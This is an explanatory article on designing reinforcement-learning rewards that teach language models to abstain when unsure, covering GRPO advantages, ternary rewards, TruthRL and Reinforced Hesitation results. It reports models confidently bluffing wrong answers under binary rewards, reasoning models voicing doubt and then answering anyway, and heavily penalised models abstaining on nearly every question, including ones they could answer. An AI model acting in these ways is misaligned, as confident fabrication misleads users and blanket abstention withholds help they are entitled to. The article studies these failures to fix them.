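# Reinforcement learning for calibrated abstention: designing rewards that teach a language model when not to answer

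## Why trained models guess, and what abstaining well would mean

Every language model has questions it cannot answer reliably, and the most useful response to those is often "I don't know". Abstention here means declining to answer because no reliable answer is available, which is different from refusing a harmful request. A model's abstention is calibrated when it declines the questions it would probably get wrong and answers the ones it would probably get right. Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each response a numerical reward and making the kinds of response that earn more reward more likely. Developers use it widely to raise accuracy on questions with checkable answers, but in its usual form it discourages abstention.

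A binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer and an abstention score the same. If the model's answer has probability q of being correct, answering earns q on average and abstaining earns 0. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about one time in 365, earns about 0.003 on average. A model that maximises this reward will therefore never say "I don't know" when q is above zero.

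### How the incentive enters the model

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this kind of training, including in experiments on abstention. It takes four steps for each question.

1. The model generates a group of responses to the same question. Sampling involves chance, so the responses differ.
2. A checker compares each response with a reference answer, or runs a test on it, and assigns a reward.
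3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and, in the standard version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the response's advantage: A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by moving a probability, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference model.

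The table gives the advantages under a binary and a ternary reward for a group of four responses: one correct, two wrong and one abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the ternary reward to train models to abstain, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Response | Binary reward | Reward − mean | Advantage | Ternary reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
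|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.25 | +1.51 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.30 |

The binary reward strengthens the model's tendency to attempt an answer, even though two of the three attempts failed and each wrong answer has the same advantage as the abstention. This is because the correct answer is also an attempt, and it raises the average advantage of the three attempts to +0.08 before the division, compared with −0.25 for the abstention. Under the ternary reward the signs reverse, with the attempts averaging −0.08 and the abstention receiving +0.25.

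If no response in the group is correct, the binary reward gives every response 0, every advantage is 0, and the question contributes nothing to the update. An abstention's advantage under a binary reward is therefore never positive, even on questions the model cannot answer. Wei and colleagues make the same point with a group of two, one abstention and one wrong answer. In their training runs, the binary reward soon brought abstention close to zero.

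*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a more general version of this calculation. For the variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it shows that the expected push from one question is proportional to h(1 − h) times the gap in average reward between attempting and abstaining, where h is the probability that the model attempts an answer. The sign of the gap determines whether the push is toward attempting or abstaining. The push fades as h approaches 0 or 1, because a group then rarely contains both attempts and abstentions for the algorithm to compare. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which moves the point at which the push changes direction.

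### Benchmarks that grade the same way

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the best-known statement of the incentive problem, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident falsehoods to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. They prove that this produces errors even if the corpus contains none, and that arbitrary facts are the worst case because no pattern connects one to another. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise responded "I don't know" would avoid such errors, so the proof does not show that they are unavoidable.

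Kalai and colleagues explain why the errors survive later training by analogy with school exams, where a student who bluffs sometimes gets a mark that a blank answer would not. Under binary grading, abstaining is never among the best responses, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a scale from 1 to 10, and may still score an honest admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains fabrications. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four other popular tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) also give no credit for abstaining. It also notes that a random guess has a better expected score than abstaining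 on multiple-choice questions, while on open-ended ones the model needs some idea of the answer before guessing helps.

It is less certain how much benchmarks contribute to the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language post about the paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They are thought to contribute indirectly, because developers use scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models. This is an inference about how laboratories work, not a measurement. No such inference is needed when the binary grade is itself the training reward, as the GRPO calculation shows.

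Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ. A model that has probability q of being right earns q − λ(1 − q) on average by answering, which is above zero exactly when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is the break-even confidence, t, and a test designer can set it by choosing λ = t/(1 − t). A t of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a t of 0.75 needs 3, and a t of 0.9 needs 9. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) The suggested instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then lists the points. The idea is decades old. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) credit C. K. Chow's 1970 work with formalising the trade-off between making errors and rejecting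 cases. Some school examinations, such as India's JEE, have also long subtracted marks for wrong answers.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question is the newer idea. It lets one model adjust how often it abstains and do well at both high and low penalties. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains more often scores better under a high penalty and one that answers more often scores better under a low penalty, so no imperfect model is best under both.

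Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*. They used four leading models of late 2025 and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They gave each model a simple safeguard, which was to produce two answers and abstain if they disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard looked harmful. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score, for instance, from 0.71 to 0.61, although the model made fewer errors. With a stated penalty of 1 for errors, it raised the same model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The safeguard also scored slightly higher when the stated penalty was zero, but that comparison is not like for like, because at zero it picked the better of the two answers and did not abstain.

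All four models abstained more when told that errors carried a higher penalty, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question.

### Two reasons to abstain

The discussion so far has treated abstention as a response to a low q, which can have two different causes. The first is that the question has a correct answer, but the model doesn't know enough to produce it reliably. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and requested an answer only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. A better-informed model could give the correct date.

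The second cause is that the question is unanswerable as posed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned. More veterinary knowledge would not help the model answer, so the right response is to ask for the weight.

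AbstentionBench is a collection of 20 datasets that mix questions a model should answer with questions it should not. It sorts the reasons for abstaining into six scenarios. The examples below are illustrations, except for the one about the dog.

| Scenario | What is wrong with the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists, and more detail would not help | What was the name of the first person to make fire? |
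| False premise | It rests on a false statement | When did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? |
| Underspecified context | The situation described lacks a necessary detail | How much prednisone should I give my dog at 5 mg/kg? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the person is asking for | What is the population of Georgia? (the country or the US state) |
| Stale information | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Who is the current prime minister of Japan? |
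| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience | Is Lisbon a nicer city than Rome? |

Kirichenko and colleagues say that the scenarios overlap and leave some cases out. They also count caveats and partial answers as abstention, not only a bare "I don't know". Stale questions don't fit well among the unanswerable ones, because a person with today's newspaper could answer them. They are closer to the birthday case, except that the model may have learned an answer that used to be right and may still give it confidently.

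For setting a reward, an unanswerable question can be treated as one where q is zero. But the model may not represent that q is zero, and the evidence suggests that the two causes leave different traces in it. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) examined models of 2 to 8 billion parameters from three families and found that a model's confidence in its answer tracks whether the answer is correct, but not whether the question had an answer. For example, a model can be quite sure of the dose for a dog whose weight it has made up. On naturally occurring questions with false premises, classifiers trained to predict answerability from the models' outputs scored between 0.50 and 0.54, where 0.50 is chance. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, recovered much of the missing signal. If this pattern holds in larger models, a single threshold on answer confidence will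 catch many questions whose answers the model doesn't know, but miss many that have no answer.

### Scoring a hundred questions

Judging whether a model abstains well takes more than one number. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It can reliably answer 60, it lacks the knowledge to answer 25, and the remaining 15 are unanswerable. It should abstain on the last two groups, 40 questions in total.

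| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the model's knowledge | 48 | 4 | 8 | 60 |
| Beyond the model's knowledge | 2 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| Unanswerable | 0 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

If a model answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 20 of those 70 wrong, its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 70%. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 20 out of 70, or about 29%. Neither measure requires anyone to decide which abstentions were justified.

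The other measures do require it. Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were warranted, here 22 out of 30, or 73%. Abstention recall is the share of warranted abstentions that the model made, here 22 out of 40, or 55%. Abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 63%. F1 can be misleading. A model that abstained on all 100 questions would be useless, but its recall of 100% and precision of 40% would give it an F1 of 57%, not far below that of the model in the table.

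Deciding whether abstention is warranted is easy for the unanswerable questions, which are labeled in the dataset, but harder for the others, because models differ in what they know. When preparing some of their training data, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each question and marked it as outside the model's knowledge only if none was correct. Under this strict test, a question that the model answers correctly just once counts as known.

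An error rate that counts abstentions in its denominator can understate how often a model is wrong when it answers. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI's New Research Blames Industry Benchmarks for AI Hallucinations* reports OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two of its models. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but its selective risk was about 76% at 99% coverage, compared with about 54% at 48% coverage for the newer one. So gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, although its error rate over all questions was 26%. At an error penalty of 1, it would score −0.04 per question, against −0.51 for o4-mini and 0 for a model that always abstained.

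### Calibrated confidence and what a model does with it

Good abstention depends on an estimate of q, and the usual standard for such an estimate is calibration. The statistician A. P. Dawid illustrated calibration in 1982 with a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, about 70% of the answers to which a model assigns 70% confidence should be correct. Pretrained models are often close to calibrated. OpenAI's histograms for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

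To abstain selectively, a model needs confidence that is not only calibrated but also higher on the answers it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster can announce a 50% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a model that is right on half its questions and reports 50% confidence on each is calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which questions to decline.

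Even a model with both properties may never abstain. Suppose its confidence on some question is 0.3, and this estimate is accurate. Under a binary reward the best response is still to answer, and training will have reinforced answering at 0.3 and at 0.03 alike, so the model can have accurate confidence without using it to decide whether to answer.

There is some evidence of this gap in models that reason at length before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that these models often expressed uncertainty about an unanswerable question in their written reasoning, then gave a definite final answer anyway. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as they caution, written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determines an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that reasoning models have an internal grasp of whether a problem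 is solvable but fail to express it by abstaining.

Terven and colleagues separate three operations: learning a score that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, calibrating that score as a probability, and applying a threshold to it. A failure to abstain can come from any of the three, and each needs a different fix, so more accurate probabilities won't help a model that applies no threshold.

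Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration to mean that a model, given any stated threshold t, answers when its chance of being correct is above t and abstains when it is below. An evaluator can check this without asking the model for a probability, by giving it the same questions at several thresholds and comparing how often it is right and wrong at each.

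## Setting the reward for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A ternary reward pays most for a correct answer, less for an abstention and least for a wrong answer. The three values together fix the break-even confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns u, an abstention earns v and a wrong answer earns w. A model whose answer has probability q of being correct earns qu + (1 − q)w on average by answering, and v by abstaining. Answering is the better choice when

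q > (v − w) / (u − w).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence, t. Its numerator is the reward lost by answering wrongly instead of abstaining, and its denominator is the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, t is λ/(1 + λ), the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' proposal for tests.

With these rewards, answering instead of abstaining gains (1 + λ)(q − t) on average. A wrong choice between the two therefore loses little reward when q is close to t and more when it is further away. At λ = 9, where t = 0.9, answering a question with q = 0.89 loses 0.1 on average, while answering one with q = 0.6 loses 3.

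| Error penalty λ | Break-even confidence t | Average reward for answering at q = 0.6 | At q = 0.8 | At q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The first row is the binary reward.

### The same rule on other scales

Papers on abstention use different forms of the reward, but the ones below all express the same rule. Adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying all three by the same positive number, leaves t unchanged because the constant or multiplier cancels in the formula.

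| Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Break-even confidence | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −λ | λ/(1 + λ) | λ |
| 1 | c | 0 | c | c/(1 − c) |
| 1 − t | 0 | −t | t | t/(1 − t) |
| 1 | r | −1 | (1 + r)/2 | (1 + r)/(1 − r) |

He, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that the third form prevents any single error from dominating an update. A threshold of 0.99 needs a penalty of only 0.99 in the third form, compared with 99 in the first. In the fourth form, abstaining can be the better choice even when r is negative. With r = −0.5, for example, it is better than answering when q is below 0.25.

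### What an ideal model would do

He and colleagues also derive what the rule guarantees. Suppose a model knows q for every question and follows the rule exactly. Each answer it gives then has a chance above t of being correct, so its overall accuracy on the questions it answers is at least t. It will usually be higher, because t is the minimum for each answer. Given three questions with q of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, an ideal model with a t of 0.75 answers the first two and is right 87.5% of the time. A developer who wants 90% accuracy overall may therefore need a t below 0.9. The rule does not guarantee any coverage, and if no question has a q above t, the ideal model abstains on all of them.

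He and colleagues caution that this describes idealised behaviour and is not an empirical guarantee. The reward depends only on whether a particular answer was right and gives the model no estimate of q, so the model can learn to abstain only from differences between questions that it can detect. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *Abstention as an Action*: a model that has only some internal signal to go on does best by comparing t with the average q of all the questions that produce the same signal. Suppose half the questions have a q of 0.9, half have a q of 0.1, and the model cannot tell them apart. The average q is 0.5, so the best policy is to abstain on all of them at λ = 3 and answer all of them at λ = 0.5. No value of λ will teach the model to answer one half and abstain on the other.

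### How GRPO can hide the size of the penalty

Even a model with a good signal may not learn the intended threshold, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses. Suppose a group has seven abstentions and one answer, with λ = 9. If the answer is correct, its reward is 1, the group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its advantage is +2.65. If it is wrong, its reward is −9, the mean is −1.125 and the standard deviation is 2.98, so its advantage is −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 9. One correct answer then offsets one wrong answer, so training favours answering whenever q is above 0.5, instead of the intended 0.9.

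Che et al. prove that if a model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, it trains as if λ were 1, whatever value the designer picks. He et al. find that λ cancels out in the same way in every group with only two distinct rewards, such as a mixture of wrong answers and abstentions. The penalty's size can affect the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare in their training runs and became rarer.

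A designer can avoid the problem by subtracting the group mean and leaving out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. Choosing λ = 1 also avoids it, since the intended and effective penalties are then equal. Che and colleagues cite this as one reason TruthRL, which uses that penalty, could succeed. They also identify conditions under which a penalty drives a model to abstain on every question, which leaving out the division does not prevent.

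### TruthRL: a penalty of 1

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trace ternary rewards for question answering to a 2019 paper by Godin and colleagues. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) used reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), which automatically builds pairs of better and worse responses, includes "I don't know" among the responses to be ranked, and trains a separate reward model on the pairs. TruthRL has no separate reward model and gives the language model a reward of +1, 0 or −1 directly, using GRPO.

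Wei and colleagues explain their choice of reward using a group of two responses, an abstention and a wrong answer. Their binary reward gives both responses −1, so each has an advantage of zero. Their ternary reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer an advantage of −1.

Wei and colleagues' training curves follow this logic. Under the ternary reward, abstention rose steadily on questions whose groups held only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell on questions whose groups held abstentions and at least one correct answer. They describe the second kind of group as penalising abstention, but it does so only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, because otherwise an abstention does not score below the group mean. *TIAR* (2026) reaches the same threshold of 0.5 from the success rate of the group's attempts, and objects that a fixed threshold treats all questions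 as equally difficult. The objection is doubtful, because a hard question already has a lower q. The threshold reflects how bad an error is, which need not depend on difficulty.

#### Results

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions paired with retrieved web pages. They prompted the models to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, and used a larger language model to grade the answers against references. The table gives the CRAG results for the Llama model when it could read the retrieved pages.

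| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Selective risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 47 |
| Supervised, on reference answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 49 |
| Supervised, with "I don't know" as the label for questions the model never got right | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 41 |
| RLKF | 49.5 | 30.6 | 19.9 | 38 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 40 |
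| GRPO, ternary reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 26 |

Training with the ternary reward more than halved the untrained model's wrong answers and increased its correct ones. Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. On the hardest questions, where almost no method produced a correct answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. Models trained only for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of these questions.

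The rise in correct answers was not typical. The next table compares the untrained models with the ternary-reward models on CRAG and on three question sets not used in training: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require combining several facts.

| Setting | Llama: correct (%) | Llama: wrong (%) | Qwen: correct (%) | Qwen: wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, with retrieval | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 | 49.0 → 50.4 | 38.4 → 17.3 |
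| Natural Questions, with retrieval | 44.9 → 53.7 | 50.7 → 24.9 | 50.1 → 47.6 | 41.1 → 21.2 |
| HotpotQA, with retrieval | 44.6 → 52.3 | 49.0 → 14.9 | 43.8 → 43.9 | 43.6 → 10.7 |
| MuSiQue, with retrieval | 12.5 → 15.0 | 73.0 → 15.9 | 11.5 → 8.4 | 62.8 → 9.0 |
| CRAG, no retrieval | 40.1 → 38.7 | 44.5 → 16.3 | 30.6 → 24.9 | 48.1 → 8.7 |
| Natural Questions, no retrieval | 43.9 → 43.8 | 49.2 → 30.9 | 27.7 → 23.5 | 60.1 → 25.0 |
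| HotpotQA, no retrieval | 34.0 → 33.2 | 53.9 → 18.9 | 24.6 → 22.5 | 60.7 → 12.7 |
| MuSiQue, no retrieval | 10.5 → 8.2 | 64.7 → 16.0 | 7.9 → 3.6 | 76.7 → 5.3 |

With the ternary reward, wrong answers fell in all 16 comparisons, but correct answers also fell in ten of them, including all eight without retrieval. The binary reward raised accuracy in all 16, and its model was more accurate than the ternary-reward model every time. The ternary reward therefore reduces correct answers relative to the binary reward, though the general benefit of training can hide this loss.

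With t = 0.5, an ideal model would get at least half of its answers right. In the table, this held on CRAG in all four cases. It failed for both models on MuSiQue, with and without retrieval, and for Qwen on Natural Questions without retrieval. On MuSiQue without retrieval, the Llama model gave about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so it would have earned a higher training reward by abstaining every time.

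#### Changing the reward

Wei and colleagues also trained the Llama model with abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5. The last two columns show the resulting models' scores at two values of the error penalty λ. The score is the percentage correct minus λ times the percentage wrong.

| Abstention reward | t | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
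| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But they measure truthfulness as correct minus wrong answers, which is the score at λ = 1 and exactly what the neutral reward trains for. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer (λ = 3), the model trained with the +0.5 reward scores higher.

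An independent replication casts doubt on how much control the abstention reward gives. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained TruthRL with the same three abstention rewards, using three models and three sets of factual questions, without retrieval. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards, although t ranged from 0.25 to 0.75. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% with a reward of −0.5 to 46% with +0.5, when it should have fallen. GRPO's normalisation could contribute to this insensitivity but can't fully explain it, because Wei and colleagues used the same normalisation and saw coverage fall from 85% to 66% over the same range.

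More elaborate rewards did not improve on the simple ternary reward. One variant gave +1 for abstaining on questions that the untrained model had never answered correctly in 256 attempts. This raised the binary reward's average score over the four question sets from 4.5 to 11.7 but lowered the ternary reward's from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues attribute the loss to labels that stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training. They also tried three ways of rewarding good reasoning. One improved the reasoning scores, but all three slightly lowered truthfulness.

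The choice of grader mattered far more. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with simple rules, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and gave almost no correct answers, probably because the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a grader rejects a fraction e of correct answers, an answer with probability q of being correct is rewarded with probability only q(1 − e), and the break-even confidence rises from t to t/(1 − e). At t = 0.5, a grader that rejects half of all correct answers raises the break-even confidence to 1, so answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

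### Reinforced Hesitation: a separate model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) start from the view that no single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, and trains a separate model for each λ. They used Dr. GRPO, so normalisation did not remove the effect of the penalty's size.

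In their most controlled experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles at penalties (λ) from 0 to 20. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out which of five to seven people are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and 84% of its answers were correct. That share rose to 95% at λ = 1, 97% at λ = 2 and over 99% at λ = 10. The models abstained mostly on the harder puzzles. Around step 80 of training, the λ = 10 model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. At λ = 20, the model abstained on everything.

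Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| λ | t | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Accuracy of answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 95.8 |

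A penalty of 1 removes nearly half the wrong answers and lowers correct answers by less than one point. The last increase, from 5 to 10, lowers correct answers by 19 points and wrong answers by 2.5, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report.

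The penalty led to much more abstention on medical exam questions. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. With no penalty, it answered every question and was right half the time. With a penalty of λ = 2, it answered 21% of the questions with 75.5% accuracy, and at λ = 5 it answered 7% with 87% accuracy. At λ = 10, it abstained on 99.6% of them.

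Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether the abstentions were warranted by giving the λ = 0 model the problems on which each of the other models had mostly abstained. The λ = 0 model was right 34% of the time on the MATH problems that the λ = 1 model declined, against 88.5% overall, so the λ = 1 model was declining hard problems. The λ = 0 model was right 75% of the time on those that the λ = 10 model declined. The λ = 10 model gave up many problems it could probably have solved, but a 75% chance of being right is too low to justify answering at that penalty.

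#### Using an abstention to route a question

Mohamadi and colleagues use several models with different penalties in a method they call cascading. Each question goes first to the most cautious model. If that model abstains, the question passes to the next most cautious, and so on down to the λ = 0 model. On MATH, the cascade answered 90.0% of problems correctly with an average of 1.58 model calls per problem. The majority answer from 16 attempts by the λ = 0 model was correct on 91.1% of problems, but required about ten times as many calls.

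However, the full cascade loses most of the reduction in wrong answers because its last model almost never abstains. Of the final answers, 10.0% were wrong, close to the 11.4% from the λ = 0 model alone. Stopping one model earlier left 88.5% correct, 6.9% wrong and 4.6% unanswered, which is hardly better than the λ = 1 model alone (87.6% correct and 6.3% wrong).

A version that needs fewer resources asks the same model again whenever it abstains, relying on random sampling to produce a different line of reasoning. On the knights-and-knaves puzzles, allowing the λ = 1 model up to 64 attempts raised its correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Wrong answers also rose, from about 3% to 7%.

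Mohamadi and colleagues also tried stating the penalty in the prompt of a single model, which responded only weakly.

### Varying the reward for abstention on small models

Jha and colleagues set the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining, r. They trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on about 8,000 questions. Their results on MedMCQA follow.

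| r | t | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. The small differences in the table could be due to chance, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention is far too large for that.

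The break-even rule may explain why the two models differ. Before training, Granite was right on 47% of the questions. If it can barely tell which ones it will get right, every question has a q of about 0.47 from its perspective, and the best policy switches from answering everything to abstaining on everything as t passes that value. Qwen was right on 67.5%, so even a t of 0.65 is below its average. An abstention reward that suits one model can therefore make another abstain on every question.

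On open-ended MATH problems, Granite trained with r = −0.25 never abstained. It had abstained on only 0.03% of the problems before training, and reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a response that never appears among the samples. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained the model to imitate a set of answers in which a random 30% had been replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, this model answered 35% of problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. They present this as a success because the share of wrong answers had roughly halved from the untrained model's 54%.

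At an error penalty of 1, the model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 32, against 9 for the model that had learned to abstain. It never abstained, and was right on 66% of questions and wrong on 34%. Random "I don't know" labels teach a model to produce the phrase but contain no information about when to use it. Jha and colleagues also tried placing the labels on the questions that the model had got wrong. The result was even worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong, which they attribute to the high share of "I don't know" labels, around 60%.

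### Choosing the penalty from the cost of an error

The error penalty λ is how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, divided by how much better a correct answer is than an abstention. Suppose a company's chatbot can pass a question to a member of staff at a cost of h, a wrong answer costs m to put right, and a correct answer costs nothing. Then λ = (m − h)/h, and the confidence threshold for answering is t = 1 − h/m. Both depend on the cost of abstaining as much as on the cost of a mistake. If handing over costs $5 and a mistake costs $50, t is 0.9 and λ is 9. If handing over costs $20 and a mistake still costs $50, t drops to 0.6 and λ to 1.5.

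Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A λ of 100 would require 99% confidence to answer, but their own medical model already stopped answering at λ = 10. They recommend choosing λ by checking error rates, abstention rates and the reward under real-world penalties on a set of development questions.

The penalty used in training doesn't have to match the one that reflects how harmful wrong answers are in practice. Mohamadi and colleagues scored each of their MATH models at every penalty, and the model trained at the matching penalty scored highest in three cases out of five. At a penalty of 5, for example, the model trained at 2 scored 0.571 per problem, while the model trained at 5 scored 0.561. A developer can therefore train models at several penalties, score each one at the penalty that reflects the actual harm, and keep the best.

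Such a comparison also helps distinguish justified caution from a training failure. The medical model's near-total abstention at λ = 10 may have been justified, because the break-even confidence was 0.91 and none of the medical models had reached that accuracy even on the few questions they chose to answer. The puzzle model's total abstention at λ = 20 was not justified, because it scored 0 at that penalty while the model trained at λ = 10 scored 0.559.

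## Training on questions labelled as unanswerable

An alternative to penalizing errors is to label some training questions "should abstain" in advance and reward abstention only on those. The labels give a direct signal about which questions to decline, whereas an error penalty, which requires the model to learn this from its own wrong answers, may give a weak one. However, if a label is wrong, the model is rewarded incorrectly on that question.

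A simple reward of this kind gives 1 for a correct answer to an answerable question, 1 for abstaining on a question labelled unanswerable, and 0 for everything else. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, a question has probability s of carrying the label, and that the model's answer has probability q of being correct if the question is answerable. Answering earns (1 − s)q on average and abstaining earns s, so abstaining is the better choice when

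s > q / (1 + q).

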